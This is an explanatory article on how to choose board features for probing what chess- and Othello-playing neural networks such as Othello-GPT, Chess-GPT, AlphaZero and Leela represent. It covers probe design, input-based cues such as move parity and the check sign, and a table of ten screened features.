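# Choosing board features to test what game-playing models represent

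## Game-playing models, probes and board features

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks compute between input and output, and many of its test cases are networks that play chess or Othello. Board games are useful because their rules settle almost any factual question about a position, so a short program can correctly label millions of positions. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to predict some fact about the board from the network's internal numbers. If the probe scores well on games not used in its training, that suggests, but does not prove, that the network represents that fact.

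Suppose a probe reads whose turn it is from a chess network with 100% accuracy. White and Black alternate, so the probe could score just as well on a network that tracks only whether the number of moves so far is odd or even as on one that follows the whole game. A better experiment tests a fact about the board for which those two networks would give different scores.

A board feature is a quantity that a probe has to predict and that can be computed exactly from a game position, using the rules or a fixed formula. Examples include the side to move, the colour of the disc on a given square, and the difference between the two players' material. The White player's skill is not a board feature, because players of very different strength can reach the same position.

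### The two games

Othello players place discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre, and Black moves first. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) split the conditions for a legal move into three: the square must be empty, the new disc must flank opposing discs, and it must be the player's turn. Flanking means enclosing an unbroken line of opposing discs, in any of the eight directions, between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The enclosed discs then flip to the new disc's colour.

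Suppose Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and White with discs on D5 and E4. Black plays F4, which encloses E4 between F4 and D4 and turns it black. White answers with F3, which encloses E4 on the diagonal between F3 and D5 and turns it white again. E4 has changed colour twice in two moves without either player playing there.

Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, players alternate turns, except that a player who cannot flank any of the opponent's discs forfeits the turn and the opponent moves again. A player who has a legal move may not pass. The game ends when neither player can move, after at most 60 moves.

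In chess, White moves first and the players alternate, without passing, until the game ends. Each side has six types of piece (king, queen, rook, bishop, knight, pawn). A piece captures by moving onto an opposing piece's square and removing it, except in an *en passant* capture, where a pawn removes an opposing pawn standing beside it. A pawn that reaches the far side of the board becomes another piece, nearly always a queen. Chess squares often empty and fill again, whereas an occupied Othello square stays occupied.

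Standard chess notation gives the piece and its destination, so Nf3 is a knight moving to f3. Pawns have no letter, an "x" marks a capture, and a move number comes before each of White's moves. UCI notation gives only the starting and finishing squares, so the same knight move is g1f3, and it doesn't mark captures.

In chess, "move" can mean one player's turn or a pair of turns. A ply is one player's turn. The ply number is the number of plies played so far, and its parity is whether that number is odd or even. When the ply number is even, White is to move in chess, while in Othello Black is to move, at least until a player passes. Numbering in the literature can differ from this by one. For example, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) give Black the odd timesteps in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*.

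### What each model receives

A move-sequence model receives only the list of moves. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained to continue Othello transcripts in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). It is a transformer, the kind of network used in large language models, with 8 layers and vectors of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens (units of input), one for each square outside the central four. After the two moves above, its entire input is the token for F4 (number 40 in the vocabulary) followed by the token for F3 (number 39). The vocabulary has no token for a pass or for E4, although E4's colour affects which moves are legal next.

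The network learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Researchers were still using it in November 2026, when Cao and colleagues studied how rule violations show up in its internal numbers.

Karvonen (2024) describes Chess-GPT in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*. The model reads up to 1,023 characters of standard chess notation, one at a time, and predicts the next character from an alphabet of 32. Karvonen trained an 8-layer and a 16-layer version, both with 512-number vectors, on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. Between 99.6% and 99.8% of their moves are legal. Earlier, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, had fed a similar network UCI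 notation with one token per square. They wrote that to produce a legal move, such a network has to work out whose turn it is, where all the pieces stand, and which of them can move where.

A board-input model doesn't need to do that work because it receives the position itself. The standard example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for chess, shogi and Go. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine with a similar design. For chess, both take in a stack of 8×8 grids of numbers called planes. One plane has a 1 wherever the player to move has a pawn and a 0 everywhere else, another does the same for that player's knights, and the other pieces on both sides have their own planes. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), which introduced AlphaZero, lists 119 input planes for chess, because the input includes the last eight positions,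 castling rights, the player's colour and several counters.

The planes describe the board from the perspective of the player to move. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) explains that the encoding first flips the board horizontally and vertically when Black is to play. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that Leela's encoding likewise labels pieces "player" and "opponent" instead of white and black, and turns the board to match.

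Here is one chess position, after 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 with Black to move, as four networks would receive it.

| Network | Kind | Input |
|---|---|---|
| Chess-GPT | move-sequence | 13 characters, counting spaces: 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 |
| The network of Toshniwal and colleagues | move-sequence | 6 tokens: e2, e4, e7, e5, g1, f3 |
| AlphaZero | board-input | Six planes for Black's pieces, then six for White's, with the board turned round so that Black's e5 pawn appears on d4 and White's f3 knight on c6; earlier positions; a side-to-play plane; castling rights and counters |
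| Leela | board-input | Twelve planes of "player" (Black) and "opponent" (White) pieces on a turned board, plus planes for side to move, castling rights and similar facts |

The difference in input changes what a probe can show. Finding the knight on f3 inside Chess-GPT is informative because no single token settles that it is there, since a later move or capture may remove it. Finding the same knight inside Leela only recovers something that was in the input. Side to move is an even clearer case. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes Leela's full input as 112 planes, one of which is devoted to side to move, and the code library lczerolens fills that plane with ones whenever Black is to move. Researchers who probe board-input models therefore tend to look for features that aren't given directly in the input, such as threats, king safety or, in the work of Jenner and colleagues,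 the best move two turns ahead.

### Activations and probes

Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way from input to output. In a transformer, each token has its own vector of activations, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its results to that vector before passing it to the next layer. For a 59-token Othello transcript, Othello-GPT's eight layers produce 472 of these vectors, each 512 numbers long. The vector at a given move can depend only on that move and the ones before it.

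To train a linear probe for side to move, a researcher first freezes the chess network, so that nothing in the experiment alters it. The researcher then runs a few thousand games through it, storing the residual-stream vector $x$ from one layer at the end of every move, and replays the same games in an ordinary chess program to record who is to move. The last step is to fit 512 weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

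$$p(\text{White to move}) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

comes out near 1 when White is to move and near 0 when Black is. The probe can do nothing except take a weighted sum and squash it into a probability.

For a feature with more than two values, the probe has one set of weights per value. Li and colleagues used three sets for each Othello square (black, white and empty), and Karvonen used thirteen for each chess square (twelve kinds of piece and "blank"). For a count or a balance, the probe skips the squashing step and uses the weighted sum itself as the prediction. Researchers usually score these predictions with $R^2$, which is 1 if they are perfect and 0 if they are only as good as always guessing the average.

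With character-level or square-level input, the researcher also has to decide where in the sequence to probe. After the characters "2.Nf", for example, the move is incomplete, so there is no new position yet. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) trains and tests its chess probes only at tokens that complete a move, which are identified by a program separate from the network.

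A probe has to be scored on games that were not used to fit it. Karvonen fitted probes on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000, all outside the network's training data. Splitting by whole games is more careful because consecutive positions differ by a single move, so fitting a probe on one position can improve its score on the next. Li and colleagues instead split individual pairs of activations and labels at random, 80 to 20, so positions from the same game can appear in both sets. That probably inflates the score of a linear probe with about 1,500 weights per square very little, but a larger probe can memorise more. McGrath and colleagues also split individual positions, after removing duplicates.

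The nonlinear probe that Li and colleagues used takes many weighted sums of the activations, sets the negative ones to zero, and then takes weighted sums of the results. The middle step lets the probe compute much more on its own than a linear probe can. For example, if a network stores two yes/no facts separately, no weighted sum of them shows whether they agree, but a nonlinear probe can easily learn to compute this, even if the network never compares them.

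A good score from a nonlinear probe doesn't show whether the model computed the board feature or the probe did. Nanda points out in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that a powerful enough probe could extract the list of moves from the activations and then compute the board from scratch. It would score perfectly, but the result would show only that Othello-GPT had kept the moves. This was a real concern for Othello-GPT, because nonlinear probes did far better than linear ones until Nanda relabelled the discs as "mine" and "theirs".

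### Why the information is always there

A network that receives a game's moves as input has information about every board feature, because the moves determine the board and the board determines the feature. People often describe probing as a test of whether a network "contains information" about a feature, but for board features the answer is already known to be yes.

Information theory makes this exact. Write $T$ for the feature, $X$ for the input and $Z$ for the activations at some layer. The mutual information $I(T;X)$ measures, in bits, how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $T$. Because the network computes $Z$ from $X$ alone, the data-processing inequality applies:

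$$I(T;Z) \le I(T;X)$$

A layer's activations cannot contain more information about a board feature than the input does. For example, if White and Black are to move equally often in a set of positions, the side to move carries one bit of information. The list of moves already determines whose turn it is, so the activations can at best preserve that bit. They can also lose it; McGrath and colleagues give the example of a function that maps every input to zero. But a network that has to predict legal moves cannot discard much of the game without predicting them less well, and if every sequence of moves produces different activations, no information is lost.

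In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proved that a language model's vectors hold exactly as much information about grammar as the original sentence does, under the mild assumption that the model never gives two different words-in-context the same vector. Many researchers dislike the paper's other conclusion, that anyone probing to measure information should always use the best-performing probe, however complicated, because a weaker one underestimates the amount.

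The logic is sound, but it defeats the purpose in board games, where the amount of information is known beforehand. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) therefore sets the best attainable accuracy for Othello boards at exactly 1, and measures how much of the gap between the accuracy of simple cues and 1 a probe closes. An ideal probe would reach an accuracy of 1 on a trained network, and also on a network with random weights, provided that network produced different activations for different games.

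Networks differ in how much work is still needed to extract the answer from them. McGrath and colleagues compare this to an image with scrambled or encrypted pixels, which holds the same information as the original but is far harder to make sense of. On this view, a layer puts existing information into a form that a limited decoder can use, and a linear probe is a deliberately limited decoder. The probe therefore tests whether the network has computed the feature and stored it in a form that is easy to extract. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field needs a formal definition of "ease of extraction".

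Karvonen argues that if a linear probe recovers the board, the network must have replayed the game, because the position of the pieces is not a weighted sum of the characters in a game record and a linear probe is too weak to do the replaying itself. This argument does not hold for every feature. Whether an Othello square is occupied is a weighted sum of the input, because a square is occupied if its token has appeared or if it is one of the central four. For that reason, Li and colleagues did not probe separately for occupied or empty, only for black, white or empty. Side to move in chess requires even less computation, because it depends only on the number of moves played.

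## What makes a board feature a good target

A chess program can compute thousands of facts about a position, but for many of them a probe's score would be very hard to interpret. The label may depend on something outside the position, the input may already contain the answer, or the feature may be useless for the network's task. Checking for these problems before training the probes avoids a lot of wasted work.

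Two published catalogues, one made for AlphaZero and one for Chess-GPT, contain both good targets and bad ones.

### The AlphaZero catalogue

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function, chosen by the researcher, that turns the network's input into a number. Their simplest example equals 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise.

They took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that evaluates a position by adding up separate scores for features such as material, mobility, king safety, threats and passed pawns. They chose this old version because earlier writing on AlphaZero's style had used it for comparison. They then programmed another 116 concepts, most of them more specific, such as whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces at once, or how many isolated pawns a player has.

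The AlphaZero study picked 100,000 games at random from the ChessBase archive, computed every concept and AlphaZero's activations for every position, and removed duplicate positions. Numerical concepts had 100,000 training positions, plus 30,000 each for validation and testing. Yes/no concepts had equal numbers of positive and negative examples, which left as few as 50,363 training positions because some concepts are rare.

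Each AlphaZero layer has 16,384 activations, enough for an unrestricted linear probe to overfit badly. Their probes therefore pay a penalty for every weight they use. For a numerical concept, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(w\cdot z_n+b-c_n\right)^2+\lambda\left(\lVert w\rVert_1+|b|\right)$$

where $z_n$ holds the activations for position $n$, $c_n$ is the concept's value there, and $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. A larger $\lambda$ pushes more of the weights to exactly zero. Yes/no concepts use the same penalty, with the weighted sum squashed into a probability, and their score is twice the accuracy minus one, so that guessing gets 0 and perfection gets 1.

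The sparsity penalty can make a probe miss information that the network represents. Suppose a network marks a capturable queen with a positive activation on the queen's square. A sparse probe may keep only the weights for squares where queens can often be captured and miss the rest, even though the network marks them all. Concepts about pawns scored low disproportionately often, and McGrath and colleagues suspect the penalty is the reason, since there are more pawns on the board than any other type of piece.

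They also ran two controls. The first trained the same probe on the network's input instead of its activations. If that probe scores just as high, it didn't need anything the network computed. The second control replaced the concept with a random number for each position. If the probe scores well on random numbers, it can fit arbitrary labels, so a good score on a real concept would be weak evidence that the network represents it.

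The input control is very useful for choosing features. The random control is weaker than it looks. Random numbers have no connection to the move number or any other cue, so a probe that relies entirely on a cue passes this control easily.

### The Chess-GPT catalogue

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) needed a catalogue of board features to evaluate sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry stands for one recognisable thing, and board games have many such things to compare the entries with.

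A board state property is a function from the game board to yes or no. Chess has 8×8×12 = 768 of them for the twelve kinds of piece on each square, and Othello has 128 for discs. Chess also has a list of strategic properties, inspired by the AlphaZero catalogue. The list has 12 properties of the whole board, such as check and fork, and two properties for each square, which are whether the opponent threatens it and whether the player to move can legally move there.

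They also trained ordinary linear probes for these properties, both on Chess-GPT's sixth layer and on a network of the same design with random weights. A selection of the scores:

| Property, for the player to move | Chess-GPT | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| In check | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Legal *en passant* capture | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Can give check | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| Fork | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Pin | 0.67 | 0.00 |
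| Can capture the queen | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Castling rights | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Has a queen | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Has both bishops | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Piece on a square | 0.98 | 0.26 |

These are F1 scores, which combine precision $P$ (the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are right) and recall $R$ (the share of true cases it finds) as $2PR/(P+R)$. F1 depends heavily on how common a property is. If a property holds in a fraction $p$ of positions, a probe that always answers yes scores $2p/(1+p)$, while one that never answers yes scores 0. So if White still had a queen in 74% of the positions, always answering yes would score 0.85, the same as the random network. The zeros for check and *en passant* may mostly reflect how rare both are.

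Karvonen and colleagues attribute the high scores on random weights to correlations with the move number and to patterns in the notation, such as the "0-0" that records castling. Either way, a score of 1.00 for "has a queen" is much less impressive than it seems.

Researchers still work from lists like these. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) looks for human concepts in a 270-million-parameter chess transformer. A fixed list limits what researchers can find. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) tested an earlier system that builds chess commentary from 21 concept probes on Leela. The earlier system scored 0.051, against 0.031 for a baseline and 0.296 for the paper's own method. The low score is only weak evidence against the 21 concepts, since a commentary system can do badly for many other reasons.

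### Exact labels

A feature should be an exact function of the position, such as whether a player has the bishop pair. One group of features in the AlphaZero catalogue violates the catalogue's own definition of a concept because it records whether the player in the original game went on to capture on a particular square. Two games can reach the same position and then continue differently, so the same position can carry both labels. No probe can get both right, so a low score could be due to either the network or the labels. The catalogue also includes a version that depends only on the position, which records whether a capture on that square is possible.

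Labels taken from human commentary are worse targets than labels computed from the board. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) collected about 10,000 annotated games of Go for *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* and labelled the positions in two ways. Some labels came from rules applied to the board, such as "four stones of one colour in a row make a wall". Others recorded whether the commentator had used a particular Go term. They scored their linear probes by the chance that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one, so guessing gets 0.5. In the two networks they studied, the probes averaged 0.96 and 0.98 on the rule-based labels, and 0.68 and 0.70 on the keywords. Commentators mention things that never happened in the game and leave out things that every player can see, and Tomlin and colleagues attribute most of the gap to this noise.

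The position must also include more than where the pieces stand. Castling rights depend on whether the king and rooks have moved, and an *en passant* capture is legal only immediately after the pawn's two-square advance. Two boards that look identical can therefore have different labels. FEN, the standard one-line text description of a chess position, includes both details, so computing labels from the full FEN is safer than using a diagram.

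Small differences in wording can change the labels too. *ChessQA* (2025), a set of chess questions for language models, defines an absolute pin as a piece that cannot move because it would expose its own king to check. Read literally, this excludes a rook that is pinned along a file but can still move along it. In the AlphaZero catalogue, the printed description of "has double pawn" is true if a file contains one or more pawns, which would make it true in nearly every position. The description presumably should say two or more. Researchers need to check the code, because it determines the labels.

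A feature with an exact formula can still be a poor match for what the network computes. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where their probe for Stockfish's total score made its largest errors. In all 12 where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave this out because its search continues through exchanges before applying the formula, but AlphaZero's network has to account for it. The errors came from the choice of feature, which the probe's accuracy score alone would not have revealed.

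### Information already in the input

A feature that the network receives directly in its input is a poor target. Castling rights are a poor target for AlphaZero for this reason. The same is true of castling rights and the side to move for the transformer in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, which reads positions as FEN strings. These contain a letter for the side to move and up to four more for castling rights. Whether a player can capture the enemy queen is a better target for both networks, because it isn't in the input and depends on the relative positions of several pieces and whether anything blocks the capture.

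A feature is also a poor target if it is a weighted sum of the input, because a linear probe can then compute it from the input alone. For example, the number of white pawns is the sum of one input plane. McGrath and colleagues could read simple piece counts from every AlphaZero layer, including the input, at every stage of training.

Move-sequence models have their own versions of this problem. Because every "x" in standard notation means one piece fewer, the total number of pieces on the board is

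$$32-(\text{number of "x" signs so far})$$

which a network could compute without knowing where a single piece stands. A network trained on UCI notation gets no such signs and has to work out whether each destination square was occupied. The same feature can fail for one network and pass for another.

### Variation among positions with the same ply number

A good target feature should vary between positions with the same ply number. Otherwise, counting moves is enough to predict it. Side to move in chess is a poor target for this reason, as is the number of discs on an Othello board, which is always four plus the number of moves played. The colour of the disc on D4 in Othello meets this requirement, because it can easily be either black or white after 20 moves.

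Partial failures are more common and easier to miss. Early in a chess game most pieces are still at home, so a probe can do well at "white rook on a1" by detecting only that the game has just begun. Karvonen and colleagues reconstructed the board using the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder trained on Chess-GPT's first layer, where linear probes find very little board information. The F1 score was 0.52 when pieces on their starting squares counted, but 0.01 when they were excluded.

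Leaving out starting squares and blanks lowered the score of the linear probe on the sixth layer only from 0.99 to 0.98. So the exclusion removes nearly all of the score a probe can get from knowing the move number, but almost none of what it gets from tracking the board. Anyone probing for chess pieces should probably do the same.

For other features, a quick check is to group the positions by ply number and always guess the most common value in each group. If these guesses are already accurate, the feature should be tested on a different set of positions or dropped.

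### Rare and nearly constant features

Probing for the number of white kings is pointless because it is always one. Features that are nearly constant are not much better, and McGrath and colleagues give low variety as one possible reason why some of their concepts scored high at every layer. The bishop pair varies enough to be a good target, since players often keep it for a while and often lose it.

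Accuracy is misleading for rare features. If 3% of positions have some feature, a probe that always predicts "no" is 97% accurate but useless. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) therefore reports F1 instead of accuracy for probes of the discs flipped by the latest move. Rarity alone needn't rule a feature out, since the *en passant* probe on Chess-GPT reached 0.96, but it does mean collecting many more games.

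Using equal numbers of positive and negative examples makes accuracy meaningful again, but other cues can still predict the label. Most positions with a passed pawn (one that no opposing pawn can stop) come from later in the game, so the move number would separate many of the positives from the negatives even in a balanced set. AlphaZero could use this cue because its input includes a move counter. Researchers who balance a data set by label should also balance it by move number.

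### A reason to track the feature

A good target is a feature the network has a use for. Otherwise, a low score doesn't show how well the network follows the game. Piece positions are a good target for Chess-GPT because it cannot reliably produce legal moves without them. The difference in the players' disc counts is a poor target for Othello-GPT. As Cao and colleagues note, the player with more discs wins at Othello, but Othello-GPT trained on games of random legal moves, in which nobody was trying to win. Karvonen and colleagues left strategic properties out of their list of Othello features for the same reason.

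A network can learn features that don't help it predict the next move. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained a transformer on random Othello games and compared squares that affected the set of legal next moves with squares that did not. Linear probes decoded the relevant squares more accurately at every layer, and the gap grew with depth, but they still decoded the irrelevant squares better than chance.

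To find out why, Rofin and colleagues separated three ways in which training can shape the activations at a given move:

- **Direct learning** comes from errors in predicting the next move.
- **Pre-caching** comes from errors on later moves, because the network looks back at the earlier activations when it makes those predictions.
- **Circuit sharing** arises because the network uses the same weights at every move, so what it learns where a square matters also gets applied where it doesn't.

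For irrelevant squares, the estimated effect of direct learning was indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −4.69 to 2.74), while pre-caching (0.55 to 3.05) and circuit sharing (2.93 to 9.91) both had positive effects. A square that is irrelevant now may matter in five moves, so the relevant test is whether the feature helps at any point in the game.

Disc difference fails even by that standard, yet a probe might read it from Othello-GPT quite well. The difference is a sum over 64 squares, and the network stores the state of each square in a form that linear probes can read. The probe could do the adding itself, so a high score would not show that the network ever counts discs. A low score would also not be evidence about whether the network tracks the board.

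### Where the probe reads

A feature also needs a definite value at the point in the game text where the probe is applied. "White knight on f3" has one after "Nf3" but not after the unfinished "Nf". Labelling every character with the most recent complete position would penalise a network for correctly predicting the rest of the move.

Karvonen and colleagues read only at the period after each move number, just before White's move. This solves the problem, but White is then to move in every example, so nobody can probe for side to move in this data. Properties such as "in check" also describe only White's king, and a result for White may not carry over to Black.

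The point in the notation where activations are read affects the activations as well as the labels. In *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, Kutasov and Steinberg studied a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 dictionary entries for Chess-GPT. Almost half of the entries in use were active mainly at one part of the notation, such as right after a period or an "x". A probe that works well at periods may therefore work badly elsewhere, even though the board is the same.

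### Empty squares in Othello

A program that kept only an unordered set of the squares played could identify every empty square in Othello, because occupancy is a weighted sum of the moves played. Whether a square is empty is therefore a weak test of whether Othello-GPT follows the game, even though the label is exact, about half the squares are empty on average, and the network needs the answer to predict legal moves.

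A transformer can identify which squares have been played almost immediately, because its attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. If a head in the first layer weights all $t$ earlier moves equally, it adds $1/t$ of a "played here" signal for each square played and nothing for the others, so a linear probe only has to distinguish $1/t$ from zero.

Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT does something very similar. They followed each move's token through the first layer's attention heads and compared the resulting vector with their probe's direction for "empty". The average cosine similarity over the 60 squares was −0.862, where −1 would mean opposite directions. So the "empty" direction is nearly opposite to the direction for "a player has moved here".

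They also measured the probe's accuracy on 1,000 games. It was 76.8% before the first attention layer and 98.9% immediately after it, before the rest of the first layer ran.

The 76.8% accuracy before attention is only slightly better than a simple baseline. At that point, the activations contain only the latest move and its place in the sequence. A probe that ignored the latest move and called every playable square empty in the first half of the game and occupied in the second half would be right 75% of the time over a full 60-move game. The network needs one attention step to reach nearly perfect accuracy, and it does so without simulating any flips.

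The same weakness inflates the accuracy of the usual probes that classify each square as black, white or empty. Garg predicted Othello boards from a summary that records who played on each square and when, but leaves out flips. The predictions were 80% accurate over all squares and only 64% accurate on occupied ones. These figures imply that roughly 45% of the squares were empty, and the summary already shows which ones those are. Reporting accuracy on occupied squares alone fixes this, because only colour depends on flips.

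### Check and the plus sign

Check may be a weak test of whether a network represents the board, despite having the best-looking scores in the Chess-GPT table, where the probe scored 1.00 on the trained network and 0.00 on random weights. Standard chess notation adds a "+" to any move that gives check. If the transcripts keep the sign, a network can detect whether White is in check from the last few characters, without working out which piece attacks the king, from where, and whether anything stands in between.

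The game records that Karvonen and colleagues print as examples of Chess-GPT's input mark check with a "+", as in "Bxc3+" and "Qxd1+". Kutasov and Steinberg tested 30 dictionary entries that earlier work had identified as perfect classifiers of check, all at the period before White's move. They deleted the "+" from the checking move, so that "Nd4+ 26." became "Nd4 26." while the position stayed the same.

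Almost none of the 30 entries became active. White was still in check, so their activity cannot have depended on the position alone. The share of moves that were legal fell from about 100% to 60%.

Chess-GPT may still be able to work out check for itself. When Kutasov and Steinberg cut transcripts off just before a "+", the network predicted the sign about 97% of the time. They included no moves without check, so this measures only how many checks it finds, but a network that ignored the board could hardly do so well. They also argue that 60% is higher than expected from a network that had no information that its king was in check.

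The 30 entries weren't just copies of the plus sign, either. One responded to checks by knights, and another mainly to checks by a bishop or queen from the upper left. The plus sign doesn't show where the attack comes from, so these entries must combine it with information about the move or the board.

Deleting the "+" from a checking move removes a cue and also misleads the model. In Chess-GPT's training data, a move without a "+" was practically never a check, so the missing sign is strong evidence that the king is safe. In the edited transcripts, that evidence was false and conflicted with the position. The drop in legal moves shows that Chess-GPT relies heavily on the sign when it is available, but it is much weaker evidence of what the model would do if it had learned from transcripts without the sign. Kutasov and Steinberg also warn that they did the work in five days and may have missed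 bugs.

The random network scored 0.00 even though it received the same plus signs. A trained network can easily learn to pick out the latest "+" and keep it separate from older ones, but an untrained network has not learned to do this. A low score on random weights therefore doesn't rule out a simple cue in the input.

Check becomes a good feature again if the probe reads earlier. At the "4" of "Nd4+", the position is complete but the "+" has not yet appeared, so a probe could test whether the model represents that the move gives check. A network trained on UCI notation never receives the "+". AlphaZero doesn't either, and McGrath and colleagues found that its score for check rose gradually over the first few layers, as one would expect if the network were computing check from the pieces.

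### Ten features screened

The verdicts below assume ordinary games. A specially built set of positions can rescue some of the features that fail here.

| Feature | Definition | Cheapest cue | Does a board-input model receive it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side to move | The player whose turn it is | Parity; exact in chess, and exact in Othello until someone passes | Yes | Reject |
| Piece on a square (chess) | Which of twelve pieces, if any, stands there | Move number, for pieces still at home | Yes | Good for move-sequence models if starting squares and blanks don't count |
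| Empty square (Othello) | No disc on the square | Whether its token has appeared; exact | Yes, from the disc positions | Reject; probe the colour of occupied squares |
| Material balance | Own minus opponent's pieces, with pawn 1, knight and bishop 3, rook 5, queen 9 | Capture signs and who made the captures | As a weighted sum of planes | Promising for move-sequence models, once compared with the cue |
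| Total pieces (chess) | All pieces on the board | 32 minus the number of "x" signs; exact | As a weighted sum of planes | Reject for standard notation; possible for UCI |
| Castling rights | The king and a rook have not moved, and that rook is still on the board | Move number and "0-0" | Yes | Weak; compare positions with the same move number |
| Check | The opponent attacks the king of the player to move | The "+" sign; exact | No | Good for board-input models and UCI; in standard notation, read before the "+" |
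| Pin | A piece cannot leave a line without exposing its own king | A recent bishop, rook or queen move; weak | No | Good, with enough positive examples |
| Fork | An unpinned piece attacks two more valuable pieces | A recent knight or pawn move; weak | No | Good, but definitions vary |
| Disc difference (Othello) | Own discs minus opponent's | Who placed each disc, ignoring flips | As a weighted sum of disc positions | Reject for a network trained on random games; a move-sequence model trained on games played to win has more reason to track it |

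## Side to move and the parity of the move count

Side to move looks like an ideal feature to start with. The label is exact, both values are about equally common, and a network cannot reliably predict legal moves without it. In chess, though, it is close to the worst available evidence that a network follows the game. White moves first and nobody may pass, so after $n$ plies from the standard starting position

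$$\text{White is to move} \iff n \text{ is even}$$

The parity of the move count determines the side to move, regardless of captures, checks, castling or promotions. This holds in grandmaster games, beginners' games and games of random legal moves. A probe that reads the side to move and a probe that reads parity therefore give identical answers at every position in every ordinary test set. Parity alone scores 100%, so no probe can beat that baseline.

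In any legal game from the standard start, the parity of the ply number determines the side to move, so no legal list of moves can separate the two for a move-sequence model. Looking for repeated boards doesn't separate them either. A king can waste a move by taking three steps to a square it could have reached in two, and the same pieces may then stand on the same squares with the other side to move, but the parity has changed too. A researcher can avoid this problem with a board-input model by giving it two positions that differ only in the side to move.

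### Parity before the first layer

A linear probe can often read parity before the network has computed anything. Othello-GPT shows why. Before its first layer, the network represents each move as the sum of two learned vectors, one for the token and one for its place in the sequence:

$$x = e_m + p_t$$

Here $e_m$ is the vector for square $m$ and $p_t$ is the vector for the $t$-th move. The network reads at most 59 moves, so there are 59 place vectors and 60 token vectors, each 512 numbers long. Let $y_t$ be 1 if $t$ is even and −1 if it is odd. The probe needs weights $w$ that satisfy

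$$w \cdot p_t = y_t \ \text{ for all 59 places}, \qquad w \cdot e_m = 0 \ \text{ for all 60 tokens}$$

These are 119 linear equations in 512 unknowns. If the 119 vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others, the equations have a solution for any values on the right-hand side. With that solution, $w \cdot x = y_t$, so the sign of the weighted sum gives the parity of every move in every game.

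In 512 dimensions, 119 random vectors are almost always linearly independent, so the argument also covers a network with random weights. Training could push some of the vectors close to dependence, and the probe would then need very large weights. That doesn't seem to have happened to parity in Othello-GPT. Nanda and colleagues found first-layer attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves, and others that attend only to the opponent's, by alternating between even and odd timesteps. First-layer heads receive only $e_m + p_t$, so they must get parity from that sum.

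The derivation holds for any label $y_t$ that depends only on the ply number, including parity. A researcher could toss a coin for each of the 59 ply numbers, label every position with the result for its ply number, and train a probe that scores 100% on new games. Splitting the data by whole games, normally the careful choice, doesn't prevent this, because every new game uses the same 59 ply numbers.

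### Giveaways in chess inputs

The derivation does not apply to Chess-GPT. The model has 1,023 places and 32 characters, and the 1,055 vectors for these cannot all be linearly independent in 512 dimensions. A character's place also doesn't determine the ply number. "1.e4" and "1.Nf" are both four characters long, but only the first is a complete move.

However, numbered notation also reveals whose turn it is. Karvonen's transcripts have a full stop before each of White's moves and only a space before each of Black's. At the end of a move, the most recent separator is therefore a full stop if White has just moved, as with "2.Nf3", and a space if Black has, as with "e5". A single attention head that copies this separator to the current character would be enough to determine whose turn it is, without counting moves or tracking pieces.

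Chess-GPT also needs to track which side is to move just to format the transcript. It predicts the next character, and the space after White's move is followed by another move, while the space after Black's move is followed by a move number.

Dropping the move numbers removes the full stops, but the side to move can still be computed from the number of tokens. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, an ordinary move takes two tokens and a promotion takes three, so the number of plies is half the number of tokens until a player promotes a pawn.

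AlphaZero receives the side to move as an input plane that repeats the same bit on all 64 squares, so a probe on the input needs only one nonzero weight. Even without this plane, the king's square would indicate the side to move in most openings, because Black's king starts on d1 and White's on e1 on the flipped board that McGrath and colleagues describe.

### Passes in Othello

Othello is the exception, because a player without a legal move has to pass. If Black plays the 51st move and White has no legal reply, Black also plays the 52nd. The move count is now even, which under the parity rule implies that Black is to move, but it is White's turn. The rule fails exactly when the number of passes so far is odd.

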